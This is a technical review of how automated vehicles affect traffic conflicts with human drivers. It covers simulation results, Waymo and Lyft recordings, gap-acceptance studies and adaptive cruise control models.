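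Drivers generally take longer to respond to braking they do not expect, and the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks during that delay. Suppose two cars travel at 14 m/s (50 km/h), 21 metres or 1.5 seconds apart. The leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the driver behind takes one second to respond. By then the closing speed has grown from zero to 6 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 18 metres. The follower then brakes as hard as the leader, so the closing speed stays at 6 m/s until the leader stops 1.33 seconds later. The cars are then 10 metres apart, and the time to collision (TTC) reaches its lowest value, 10/6 or 1.67 seconds. The follower stops one second later, 7 metres behind the leader.

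For any speed $v$, time gap $T$, reaction time $t_r$ and deceleration $b$, the TTC at the moment the leader stops is

$$TTC = \frac{v\,(T-t_r)}{b\,t_r}+\frac{t_r}{2}$$

This value is the lowest, or within 0.01 seconds of the lowest, in every case in the table. The two decelerations are the comfortable and hardest braking rates in Oliveira's control program, and 0.1 seconds is the reaction time she gives her automated vehicles.

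| Follower | Time gap | Reaction time | Lowest TTC if the leader brakes at 3.5 m/s² | Lowest TTC at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 2.50 s | 1.67 s |
| Human, slower to react | 1.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.60 s | 1.18 s |
| Human, following more closely | 1.3 s | 1.0 s | 1.70 s | 1.20 s |
| Automated | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 16 s | 9.4 s |

When the leader brakes hard, a driver who reacts 0.2 seconds later or follows 0.2 seconds closer has a conflict under the usual limit of 1.5 seconds. If both cars brake equally hard from speed $v$, they stop $v(T-t_r)$ apart, where $T$ is the time gap and $t_r$ is the following driver's reaction time. A driver whose reaction time is as long as the time gap therefore hits the leader unless they brake harder than the leader does. An automated follower can keep a third of the human's gap and still stay well clear of a conflict.

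Simulations can represent hard braking and short gaps but not drivers' surprise, because simulated drivers have no expectations about the car ahead. Simulations may therefore understate the danger if real drivers are slow to respond to unexpected braking, or overstate it if real drivers learn to leave more room.

### A rise and fall in Fortaleza

Oliveira modelled 675 metres of Washington Soares Avenue. This stretch has three lanes in each direction, signals at both ends and three bus stops. She ran the simulation thirty times at each share, with traffic at 30% and at 70% of the avenue's capacity. Each run lasted 15 minutes after a warm-up. The table gives the average number of rear-end conflicts per run, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

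| Share automated | Conflicts at low demand | Conflicts at high demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 (0–3) | 26 (10–46) |
| 25% | 4 (1–7) | 49 (25–92) |
| 50% | 6 (1–14) | 53 (32–82) |
| 75% | 5 (2–11) | 41 (26–63) |
| 100% | 2 (0–6) | 10 (4–17) |

The thesis's abstract states that automated vehicles could increase conflicts up to six times at low demand and double them at high demand. The sixfold figure is based on a rise from one conflict per run to six. Because these counts are given as whole numbers, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 13. Six conflicts among the roughly 670 vehicles in a run is also a low rate, about 9 per 1,000, compared with about 15 per 1,000 on the avenue at high demand before any vehicles were automated.

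The doubling at high demand, from 26 conflicts to 49, is better evidence. A table of significance tests in the thesis marks this increase as not significant, but the ranges suggest that the entry is a mistake. With thirty runs at each share, they imply standard deviations of roughly 9 and 16 conflicts, so the difference of 23 has a standard error of about 3.4. The accompanying text also omits this increase from its list of non-significant changes.

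In most of the conflicts, a human driver was following an automated vehicle. Oliveira reports the average number of conflicts by type of follower, so human drivers can be compared at different shares of automated vehicles. The third column below gives the number of conflicts the remaining human drivers would have had at the rate in all-human traffic.

| Share automated, high demand | Conflicts with a human follower | Expected at the all-human rate | Ratio | Ratio if the rate is six times higher behind an automated vehicle |
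|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 45 | 13 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 4.75 |

The last column assumes that vehicles mix at random and that humans following other humans have conflicts at the same rate as in all-human traffic. Under these assumptions, a rate six times as high for humans following automated vehicles fits the results at all three shares of automated vehicles. Automated vehicles had a nearly constant conflict rate when following, about 40% below that of human drivers in all-human traffic. In Munich, the automated vehicles' settings changed between shares, and the later fall in conflicts depended on that change. In Fortaleza, the settings stayed the same, and the changing mix of leader-follower pairs is enough to produce both the rise and the fall.

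The figures for human followers include a few automated vehicles. VISSIM's own driving rules take over an automated vehicle when it changes lanes or comes within 20 metres of a vehicle that is changing lanes, and Oliveira counts it as conventional if a conflict occurs then. At full automation, only about one conflict per run had a follower counted this way, so these cases are probably too rare to explain the pattern.

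In Fortaleza, Oliveira recounted the conflicts with a lower TTC limit of 1.0 second for automated followers and found no significant change in the average. A smaller reduction in the limit removed most of the rise in conflicts in Munich, but automated vehicles were the followers in about half the conflicts there at a share of 40%. In Fortaleza they were the followers in only 4 of the 49 conflicts at a share of 25%.

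### What the control program contributed

Oliveira attributes the conflicts behind automated vehicles to the vehicles' abrupt responses. Automated vehicles react within 0.1 seconds, and the simulated human drivers behind them, whose behavior follows Wiedemann's model, cannot react as quickly. Extreme braking by the automated vehicles is an unlikely cause, because they never braked harder than 5 m/s², while the human drivers reached 8 m/s².

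A fault in the control program may also have contributed. Inside a junction, the program treats the area where paths cross as the next object ahead and does not detect the car in front, so the vehicle accelerates towards 50 km/h as if the road were empty. Once it leaves the junction, it detects the car ahead and brakes. Conflicts in which the following vehicle is automated therefore cluster just beyond the junctions, especially at one exit with a bus stop less than 20 metres away. The other two stops are at least 60 metres from any junction.

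Oliveira describes this fault only for conflicts in which the automated vehicle was behind. But a human driver following the same vehicle would see it speed up through the junction and brake suddenly after it, so the fault may also have added to the conflicts with human followers. Oliveira suggests that the way VISSIM represents junctions may be partly responsible. The sixfold rate therefore applies to this control program in this simulator, and a program that tracked the car ahead through the junction might produce a much lower rate.

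### How severe the conflicts were

To compare severity, Oliveira raised the time-to-collision (TTC) limit to 3 seconds, which increased the number of conflicts across all runs from 5,893 to 92,732. She then graded each conflict's severity from 1 to 5, using TTC and the change in velocity expected in a crash (MaxDeltaV).

Conflicts with a human follower had about twice the average MaxDeltaV of those with an automated follower. At high demand, 27% of the human followers' conflicts reached level 3, compared with 3% of the automated followers'. Level 4 was rare for both, with 111 conflicts for human followers and 27 for automated ones across both demand levels. No conflicts reached level 5. The scale has different boundaries for the two kinds of follower, which may account for some of the difference at level 3 but does not affect the difference in MaxDeltaV.

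Oliveira concludes that severity does not rise with the number of conflicts at low shares of automated vehicles. Her statistical model supports this only weakly, because it compares automated followers with human followers and does not include the type of leader. Most of the extra conflicts had a human follower, so the model would need to compare humans behind automated vehicles with humans behind other humans. Even if the proportion of severe conflicts stayed the same, their number would double when the total doubled.

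### Field experiments with real drivers

In field experiments, people often follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. Most of these studies report the headway, which is the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point. Headway is slightly longer than the time gap because it includes the time a vehicle takes to travel its own length.

Rahmati and colleagues had people drive behind an automated Chevrolet Bolt at Texas A&M University. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, report that these drivers felt more comfortable behind the automated car and kept shorter headways. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) adds that their speed varied more. Zhang and Talebpour (2023), in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, chose the distance between the vehicles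 as the measurement that best captures how people's driving changes when they follow an automated vehicle.

Human drivers may respond as much to their belief that a vehicle is automated as to how it drives. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* describes a Dutch field test in which 18 people drove near a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, which looks automated but has a human driver. After overtaking it, they kept a significantly shorter headway than after overtaking an ordinary car. They also accepted smaller gaps when cutting in front of it.

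In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, ten people each drove 14 runs at up to 60 km/h, and the automated vehicle was recognisable in only some of them. According to Rahmani and colleagues, drivers who trusted the technology kept shorter headways behind the vehicle, while sceptics did not. With only ten drivers in total, the groups were very small.

### Drivers filmed behind Waymo's cars

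Waymo has published sensor recordings from its cars that show ordinary drivers who were not taking part in an experiment. Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each stretch where one driver followed another vehicle. The best-fitting parameters differed significantly between drivers behind a Waymo and drivers behind a human-driven vehicle.

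According to *MetaFollower* (2024), another analysis by Wen's team found that human drivers kept shorter headways behind automated cars, but their times to collision (TTCs) were longer and they drove more steadily. Among the summaries of this analysis, only *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* reports that driving was more volatile.

A shorter headway and a higher TTC can occur together if drivers close in more slowly on a steadier leader.

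Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also used Waymo's recordings in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* but got a different result. They compared 274 cases of a human driver following a Waymo with 1,032 of a human following a human, each at most 20 seconds long. Headways did not differ significantly, but when a human followed a Waymo, nearly 10% of time-to-collision (TTC) values were below 2 seconds, the highest proportion of any pairing. No values were that low when a Waymo followed a human.

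Most of these short TTCs were probably harmless. Only 0.28% of the values behind a Waymo combined a TTC below 2 seconds with a required deceleration above 3.35 m/s², compared with 0.19% behind a human. Hu and colleagues omit the factor of two from the usual deceleration formula, so their limit equals only about 1.7 m/s² under that formula. The rest of the short TTCs must have come from closing speeds below 6.7 m/s (24 km/h), such as when a car slowly approaches a queue.

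Drivers also stopped closer behind a Waymo, leaving a little over 2 metres, compared with a little over 3 behind a human-driven car. This smaller gap could explain some of the short TTCs at low speed. Hu and colleagues report that the TTC distributions differ significantly, but readings taken ten times a second from the same few hundred clips are not independent, so the test overstates how certain the difference is.

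The recordings can also be used to check the reaction times that simulations assume. On average, Waymo's cars took 2.42 seconds to adjust their speed after the car ahead changed its own, while human drivers took 1.80 seconds behind other humans. Hu and colleagues infer that the Waymo cars' delay was deliberate. The Waymo cars also kept longer headways, with a median of about 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.7 for human drivers. A vehicle with that much room ahead can usually slow gently, so the driver behind faces less sudden braking than in Oliveira's simulation.

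Human drivers took 1.84 seconds to respond behind a Waymo and 1.80 seconds behind a human-driven car, which is not a significant difference. The recordings therefore give no sign that people respond more slowly in ordinary following because the car ahead is automated. They provide little evidence about rare, unexpected braking, which the explanation for rear-end crashes depends on. Waymo first released recordings from this collection in 2019, and its cars may drive differently now.

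### Whether drivers really change their behaviour

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023) blame small samples for the contradictory results from Waymo's recordings. In *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, they assembled a much larger collection from 20 automated cars that Lyft ran on a fixed route in Palo Alto, California, for four months. It contains 29,449 cases of a human following an automated car and 42,892 of a human following another human, about 460 hours in total.

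In Newell's car-following model, the follower repeats the leader's movements after a fixed delay and at a fixed extra distance. When the model was fitted to the data, this delay, or time gap, averaged 1.34 seconds behind automated cars and 1.51 seconds behind human-driven cars. The samples were large enough that this 11% difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the two groups of drivers spent their recorded time differently. Drivers behind an automated car spent 55% of the time following at a steady speed, while those behind a human spent 47%. Drivers behind a human spent more time accelerating, both behind their leader (13% compared with 8%) and freely (11% compared with 6%). If people keep different gaps when they accelerate, the averages would differ even if drivers didn't respond to the kind of car ahead.

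The way these cars collect data may contribute to such differences. An automated car records the driver directly behind it, but it records one human driver following another only if both are within range of its sensors. The type of road also matters, because headways are generally shorter on roads without signals or other interruptions, as Leungbootnak, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow*. Researchers who compare drivers behind automated cars on one kind of road with drivers behind humans on another could therefore mistake an effect of the road for an effect of automation.

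Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, used the Lyft data to test three explanations that do not require drivers to treat automated cars differently. They compared similar situations within the data and also ran simulations. All three explanations turned out to contribute to the shorter headways:

- The sensors recorded the two groups in different states of following.
- Automated leaders varied less in how they drove than human leaders did.
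- Automated leaders had a different driving style from human leaders.

These explanations have different consequences for safety. If the difference comes only from the situations in which the sensors recorded people, drivers follow an automated car no more closely than they would follow a human-driven car in the same situation, and the risk is unchanged. If people follow more closely because the automated car drives steadily, they have less time to react when it brakes unexpectedly, but steadier driving also makes sudden braking less frequent.

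These findings also affect how modellers should represent human drivers. If drivers trust automated cars more, a simulation needs a separate time gap for humans behind them. If drivers are only responding to a smoother vehicle ahead, an ordinary car-following model may reproduce some of the effect without any change, provided that the simulated automated vehicles drive smoothly. Jiao and colleagues do not rule out that people also change their behaviour, but their results mean that a simulation should not attribute the full difference of 0.17 seconds to trust.

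The selection rules limit what the Lyft data can show about conflicts. Li and colleagues kept only cases where one car followed another for more than 16 seconds on a straight road, with nothing coming between them and both on the same side of any traffic light. These rules produce clean data for fitting models, but they exclude many of the places where an automated car might brake unexpectedly, such as inside a junction.

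### Automated trucks in a driving simulator

In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, 63 people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove along a simulated motorway. Each drove for about eight minutes at a time, with automated trucks making up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the surrounding vehicles. The rate of rear-end conflicts did not vary detectably with the share of automated trucks.

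Drivers nevertheless followed less closely as the share of automated trucks rose. They spent 28.5% of their following time at a time gap below 1.5 seconds when 20% of the vehicles were automated trucks, and 18.1% when 80% were. This was because they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and the proportion of their following time spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%. Their gaps behind either kind of vehicle did not change significantly with the share. As with the Lyft data, the average gap could change without drivers changing how they followed.

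Most conflicts arose when a driver came up fast on a slower vehicle, typically a few hundred metres after a slip road joined, rather than during steady following. The longer gaps therefore did not reduce conflicts. The median peak closing speed was 12.4 m/s (45 km/h), and 44% of the conflicts coincided with a simulated contact. The lead vehicle was a truck in 18% of the conflicts, although drivers spent about a quarter of their following time behind trucks.

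This is evidence against a simple link between short gaps and conflicts, but it comes from a simulated motorway, not a city street. All the trucks were automated and 15 metres long, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of automation from that of size. Real-road studies cited in the paper found that people follow trucks and vans more closely than cars. The opposite happened in the simulator, where headsets may also make distances look shorter. The lowest share of automated vehicles tested was 20%, and participants never drove in all-human traffic for comparison, so the experiment could not have detected a rise in conflicts when the first automated vehicles appeared.

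## Human drivers who cut in or cross ahead of automated vehicles

A driver who changes lanes in front of another vehicle, or crosses its path, chooses how much room to leave and relies on that vehicle to avoid a collision. If drivers expect an automated vehicle to brake every time, they may leave it less room than they would leave a human driver.

### How drivers choose a gap

A driver waiting on a side road must judge whether a gap between cars on the main road is long enough to enter. This decision is called gap acceptance. Mcity's *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022) describes it in terms of a conflict zone at the junction, which the yielding vehicle should clear before the next vehicle arrives. Automated vehicles face the same decision, and Mcity asks whether other drivers would find one too timid if it waited for a 10-second gap.

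The shortest gap a driver would accept is their critical gap. Nobody can observe it directly in traffic, because it lies somewhere between the longest gap the driver rejected and the one they took. Researchers often estimate the probability of accepting a gap instead. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, used a standard formula for this:

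$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 g)}}$$

Here $g$ is the gap in seconds, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are numbers fitted to drivers' choices. The data came from 95 people who drove up to T-junctions in a simulator. When all the traffic was human-driven, an anxious driver on their first drive had a $\beta_0$ of −5.35 and a $\beta_1$ of 0.62. That driver would accept about one in ten gaps of 5 seconds and seven in ten gaps of 10 seconds.

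### Why a vehicle that always yields loses its turn

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) applied the game to pedestrians and cars at crossings. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian in his model gave way to a conventional car but went first when the car was self-driving. Stepping out in front of a human driver is risky because the driver might be drunk or distracted, whereas a cautious automated car will stop if it has the distance to do so. Millard-Ball extends the argument to cyclists and to automated vehicles that cut in front of one another.

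The same reasoning applies to a human driver at a junction. Let $q$ be the chance, in the driver's estimation, that the other vehicle will give way. Let $B$ be the benefit of going first and $L$ the loss if the other vehicle does not give way. Compared with waiting, going first is worthwhile if

$$qB > (1-q)L \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a short wait, a driver should go first only if the probability $q$ that the other vehicle yields exceeds 99.99%. A driver who thinks that 99.9% of people would notice and brake should therefore wait, but should go if the other vehicle is certain to yield.

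The argument holds only if people can recognise automated vehicles. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that during a slow roll-out, pedestrians may wait because they cannot tell which cars a computer is driving. This caveat applies less to robotaxis, whose roof sensors are easy to see.

In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) measured how much an automated car's yielding affects who goes first. Fifty people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove up to a four-way junction with yield signs. An automated car matched their speed so that both arrived at about the same time. The car either never yielded, always yielded, or used a program trained on encounters between human drivers. The table gives the number of trials in which the human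 went first, added up from the published counts.

| Automated car | Automated car had right of way | Human had right of way | Right of way unclear | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 3 of 71 | 4 of 74 | 3 of 50 | 5% |
| Imitates human drivers | 34 of 75 | 52 of 75 | 30 of 50 | 58% |
| Always yields | 54 of 75 | 61 of 75 | 36 of 49 | 76% |

The top row mostly reflects the design, since a car that never yields will nearly always go first. In the other two rows, when the automated car had right of way, people went ahead of the human-like version in 45% of trials and ahead of the version that always yields in 72%. A car that always yields therefore often loses its turn even when it has right of way. Still, people let it go first in about a quarter of all trials, perhaps because they could not know that it would stop.

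### Exploitation or sound judgement

A driver might take a smaller gap ahead of an automated vehicle for either of two reasons. The driver may be exploiting the vehicle, forcing it to brake because it will not refuse to give way as a person might. Or the driver may have correctly judged that the vehicle brakes reliably, which makes a smaller gap ahead of it as safe as a larger one ahead of a human driver. Both reasons raise $q$ in the inequality, so we cannot infer the driver's reason from the size of the gap.

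Whether the judgement would be correct depends on the distance available for stopping. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² travels about 16 metres while braking. Oliveira gave her automated vehicles a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, which brings the total to about 18 metres. A human driver who takes one second to react needs about 30 metres. If someone blocks the lane 25 metres ahead, only the automated vehicle can stop in time. At 15 metres neither can, however reliably the automated vehicle responds.

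Drivers can also become bolder without any evidence of how a vehicle brakes. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* describes a Dutch field test in which participants were willing to pull out into smaller gaps ahead of a car that only looked automated. They sat in a parked car and lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out. The same professional driver drove the approaching car at 40 km/h every time, with or without a fake sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker on it.

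Partway through the experiment, some participants read that the self-driving car avoided risks and accurately predicted what others would do. Their mean critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, although the car drove as before. Others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their critical gaps did not change significantly. No participant actually pulled out, and all were men, most of them working in science or engineering.

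*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) found no such effect when people overtook a slow car on a simulated country road. The 30 participants believed that the experimenter was driving the oncoming car in half the trials, though a program always controlled it. Across 3,438 decisions, they overtook about as often when they believed the oncoming car was automated as when they believed a person was driving it. Mohammad and colleagues note that some studies that found smaller gaps, including the Dutch field test, had told participants how automated vehicles behave.

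That can't fully explain the difference, because critical gaps in the field test were already smaller before participants read anything about the car's behaviour. The type of manoeuvre may also contribute. An oncoming car travelling at up to 120 km/h can do little to help if an overtaking attempt fails, so its driver's reliability matters less than at a junction.

### Cutting in ahead of Waymo's cars

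*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* uses a larger sample from real traffic, taken from Waymo's recordings on highways and main roads. It compares 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of another human driver. The gap is the distance from the back of the entering car to the front of the car behind it.

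| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 m to under 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Median speed of the entering car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median slowing by the car behind in the next 2 s | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

Drivers who cut in typically left about 2 metres less space in front of Waymo's cars than in front of other cars, but they were less likely to leave under 5 metres. Higher speeds do not fully explain the shorter median gap. When the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median was 7.51 metres for Waymo's cars and 9.25 metres for the others.

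Most of these shorter gaps were not conflicts by the time to collision (TTC) measure. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the entering car was at least as fast as the Waymo, so the two were not closing and TTC was undefined. The larger speed advantage widens the gap, because the faster car is in front, although the paper treats it as a higher closing speed. At an advantage of 6.9 km/h, a gap of 7.6 metres grows to about 11.4 metres in two seconds. The Waymo typically slowed by 2.4 km/h over the same time, an average deceleration of only 0.34 m/s², which passengers would barely notice.

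The higher speeds still leave less time to react if the entering driver brakes. Dividing the median gap by the approximate speed of the car behind gives a time gap of about 0.6 seconds for a Waymo and 1.0 second for a human driver.

The paper replays an example of this. The entering car is faster than the Waymo at first but brakes during the lane change. The gap shrinks to 5.0 metres with a closing speed of 4.4 m/s, giving a TTC of 1.1 seconds, which is a conflict under the usual limit. A vehicle that reacted within 0.2 seconds could avoid a collision by braking at 2.4 m/s², but if it took a full second to react, no ordinary car could brake hard enough. The gap was already closing as the driver entered the lane, which was true of fewer than one in ten cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, although the paper calls this case representative.

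The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo's cars leave more room ahead of them than human drivers do, so people cutting in ahead of them have larger gaps to choose from. Each recording contains one Waymo and often many human-driven cars, so the two totals do not show whether drivers cut in more often on Waymos or on human-driven cars. At least one measurement is doubtful, because the median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 metres for a Waymo, which is longer than the median gap at entry. This is impossible if both are distances between bumpers, as the paper states.

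This evidence suggests that drivers cut in closer to a Waymo, but that the typical cut-in creates no immediate conflict. The shorter gaps would be more dangerous if drivers often braked just after cutting in, and the study does not report how often they did.

### Taking turns at all-way stops

At an all-way stop, every approach has a stop sign and drivers have to settle who goes first. Rahmani and colleagues found 1,185 crossing encounters and about 1,420 merging encounters at these junctions in recordings by Waymo and Lyft. They counted two vehicles as having an encounter if the post-encroachment time (PET) was up to 10 seconds and at least one vehicle had changed speed by more than 3 m/s. Most were ordinary encounters rather than near misses.

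The researchers also introduced a measure called maximum required deceleration. At each moment, they calculated how hard the vehicle that would pass second had to brake to stop before the point where the paths met. They then took the highest value up to the time the first vehicle had passed:

$$MRD = \max_t \frac{v(t)^2}{2d(t)}$$

Here $v$ is the second vehicle's speed and $d$ is its distance from that point. A car travelling at 5 m/s, 18 metres from the point, has a required deceleration of 25/36, or 0.69 m/s². A high value can mean that the first vehicle pushed in or that the second was slow to brake. The table gives the mean values.

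| | Two humans | Human passes after automated | Automated passes after human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PET** | | | |
| Waymo, crossing | 4.08 s | 3.83 s | 5.33 s |
| Waymo, merging | 3.97 s | 3.43 s | 4.73 s |
| Lyft, crossing | 4.68 s | 3.85 s | 7.35 s |
| Lyft, merging | 4.62 s | 3.33 s | 7.08 s |
| **Maximum required deceleration** | | | |
| Waymo, crossing | 0.53 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² |
| Waymo, merging | 0.58 m/s² | 0.89 m/s² | 0.38 m/s² |
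| Lyft, crossing | 0.61 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |
| Lyft, merging | 0.59 m/s² | 0.85 m/s² | 0.54 m/s² |

Rahmani and colleagues call it a paradox that automated vehicles keep wider margins while the humans who pass after them need to brake harder. The two findings describe different encounters. Whichever vehicle passes second determines the margin, and automated vehicles wait longer than people would. When humans passed second in the Waymo crossings, they left about as much time after an automated vehicle as after another human, and the difference between 3.83 and 4.08 seconds is not statistically significant.

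The researchers suggest that people need to brake harder because they cannot tell whether the automated vehicle is going or yielding, so they start slowing down later. This is a guess, because the recordings show speeds and positions but not what drivers were thinking. The braking was mild. Its mean of 0.69 m/s² is 30% more than 0.53 m/s² but far below the 3.5 m/s² that Oliveira treats as comfortable, and drivers have to brake at an all-way stop anyway.

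Whether mixed encounters appear safer overall depends on the measure. The average required deceleration, weighted by how often each order of passing occurred, is 0.54 m/s² for Waymo crossings, almost the same as between two humans. In the other three groups it is 15% to 30% higher than between humans. The average PET, however, is longer in mixed encounters in every group except the Waymo merges. A conflict count based on PET could therefore fall as automated vehicles joined the traffic, while one based on required deceleration stayed level or rose.

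Lyft's cars passed first in 43% of their encounters with human drivers, compared with 60% for Waymo's. When Lyft's cars passed second, they waited more than 7 seconds on average. They also pulled away from a standstill more gently than Waymo's.

Rahmani and colleagues also calculated, for each moment, which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their speed. With Lyft's cars, human drivers who went first had more often been on course to arrive second. The researchers conclude that people took advantage of Lyft's caution. They saw no such pattern with Waymo's cars, which moved more like human drivers. But a driver who goes ahead of a hesitating car may only be using time that would otherwise be wasted. The two companies also recorded their data in different cities, so local driving habits may explain some of the difference.

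### What simulations miss with human-only gap rules

Most traffic simulations base their rules for which gaps drivers accept on studies of human drivers around other human drivers. A simulated driver on a side road therefore treats an approaching automated vehicle like any other car. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* argues that this makes simulations underestimate how often people cut in on automated vehicles and how close they come. But drivers can also become more cautious around automated vehicles.

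Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) found that drivers at T-junctions in a simulator needed longer gaps to go ahead of automated vehicles that were recognisable and drove assertively. The assertive vehicles followed other traffic at a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and a more defensive kind at 3.5 seconds. Each participant drove among one kind on a motorway and a country road before reaching the junctions. The gaps at the junctions came from the same range whatever the vehicles' style, so any difference in response came from the vehicles' appearance or from what drivers had seen earlier.

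In traffic with assertive vehicles, the fitted equations from the 2025 study predict that an anxious driver on their first drive has a 7% chance of accepting a 5-second gap ahead of a recognisable automated vehicle and a 13% chance ahead of a human-driven one. For gaps longer than about 7 seconds, the driver is more likely to accept the gap ahead of the automated vehicle. The statistical evidence for either difference is borderline.

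Reddy and colleagues then used these equations in a SUMO simulation with 600 vehicles an hour on the main road and 200 on the side road. When 25% of main-road vehicles were automated, recognisable and assertive, the median delay on the side road was about 93 seconds, compared with about 57 seconds under gap rules from all-human traffic. Using the equations instead of those rules raised the delay by 49% when the automated share was 50%, and by 76% when it was 75%. When the automated vehicles were defensive or looked like ordinary cars, the choice between the equations and the all-human rules changed the delay by no more than 10%.

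The team measured delay rather than conflicts, but the gaps drivers choose affect both. A simulation with rules drawn from human-only traffic will produce too many crossing conflicts if people avoid short gaps ahead of assertive automated vehicles, and too few if they take shorter gaps ahead of vehicles that always yield. The error would matter most at junctions without signals, such as the priority junction where Virdi's team found an 87% fall in conflicts.

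Modellers could give simulated drivers a separate rule for which gaps to accept ahead of each kind of approaching vehicle, but they cannot derive such a rule from the Waymo cut-in study alone. It records only the gaps that drivers took, and the rule also depends on the gaps they rejected.

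## Automatic following when few other vehicles are connected

In simulations, automated vehicles usually follow the vehicle ahead using adaptive cruise control (ACC), which relies on the vehicle's own sensors, or cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which also uses messages from vehicles ahead. The messages allow shorter gaps and smoother driving, but only behind a connected vehicle. If following by sensors alone makes traffic less steady, it could cause more conflicts while few vehicles are connected.

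### How ACC and CACC set speed

Carmakers have sold ACC as driver assistance since the 1990s. Most systems keep a constant time gap, so the distance to the vehicle ahead grows with speed. In *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) explain that in the mid-1990s researchers ruled out keeping a constant distance because it could not keep a line of cars stable. The international standard for ACC allows time gaps from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, and human drivers typically keep gaps of 1 to 2 seconds.

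Carmakers do not publish their control programs. Milanés and Shladover (2014), in *Modeling Cooperative and Autonomous Adaptive Cruise Control Dynamic Responses Using Experimental Data*, therefore fitted simple equations to the measured behaviour of four Infiniti cars. For the factory ACC they used

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = k_1\,(s - vT) + k_2\,(v_L - v)$$

Here $s$ is the gap, $T$ the time gap, $v$ the car's own speed and $v_L$ the speed of the vehicle ahead. The first term corrects the gap, and the second matches the car's speed to that of the vehicle ahead. The best fit was $k_1$ = 0.23 s⁻², $k_2$ = 0.07 s⁻¹ and $T$ = 1.1 s.

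These values describe a car that reacts weakly to a speed difference. Suppose it travels at 14 m/s (50 km/h) with the correct gap of 15.4 metres, and the car ahead slows to 12 m/s. The second term produces a deceleration of only 0.14 m/s². Once the gap is 2 metres too short, the first term adds another 0.46 m/s². Most of the braking therefore comes after the gap has shrunk.

For CACC, the researchers had built their own controller, which they simplified to

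$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + k_p\,e + k_d\,\frac{de}{dt} \qquad \text{with} \qquad e = s - vT$$

The controller updates the speed at every control step from the gap error $e$ and its rate of change, with $k_p$ = 0.45 and $k_d$ = 0.25. The car ahead transmits its speed from its own instruments, so information about a speed change reaches the follower before its lidar could detect the change. This allowed a time gap of 0.6 seconds, or 8.4 metres at 50 km/h.

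### How often the vehicle ahead is connected

CACC needs two connected vehicles in a row. If 10% of vehicles are connected and the order is random, only one pair in a hundred qualifies. However, the leader can be a connected car with a human driver, so the share that matters for CACC is that of all connected vehicles, automated or not. If 10% of vehicles were automated and connected, and 30% of the human-driven ones were also connected, an automated vehicle would have a connected leader 37% of the time.

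Automated vehicles can also cooperate when several human drivers separate them. *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* (Zhao, Molnar and Yu, 2024) presents controllers for two such vehicles. They exchange their positions and speeds, so the rear one can begin to slow before a disturbance ahead reaches it through the human drivers. The last column of the table below assumes a radio range of 300 metres and 20 metres of lane per vehicle, which puts fifteen vehicles within range ahead.

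| Share connected | Connected vehicles with a connected leader | All vehicles that can follow cooperatively | Chance of a connected vehicle among the 15 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 96% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | over 99% |

Even when only 10% of vehicles are connected, most of them have another connected vehicle within range ahead. Ordinary CACC, which follows closely behind the vehicle directly in front, cannot use the connected vehicle farther ahead to shorten the gap safely, because the human driver in between may brake at any time.

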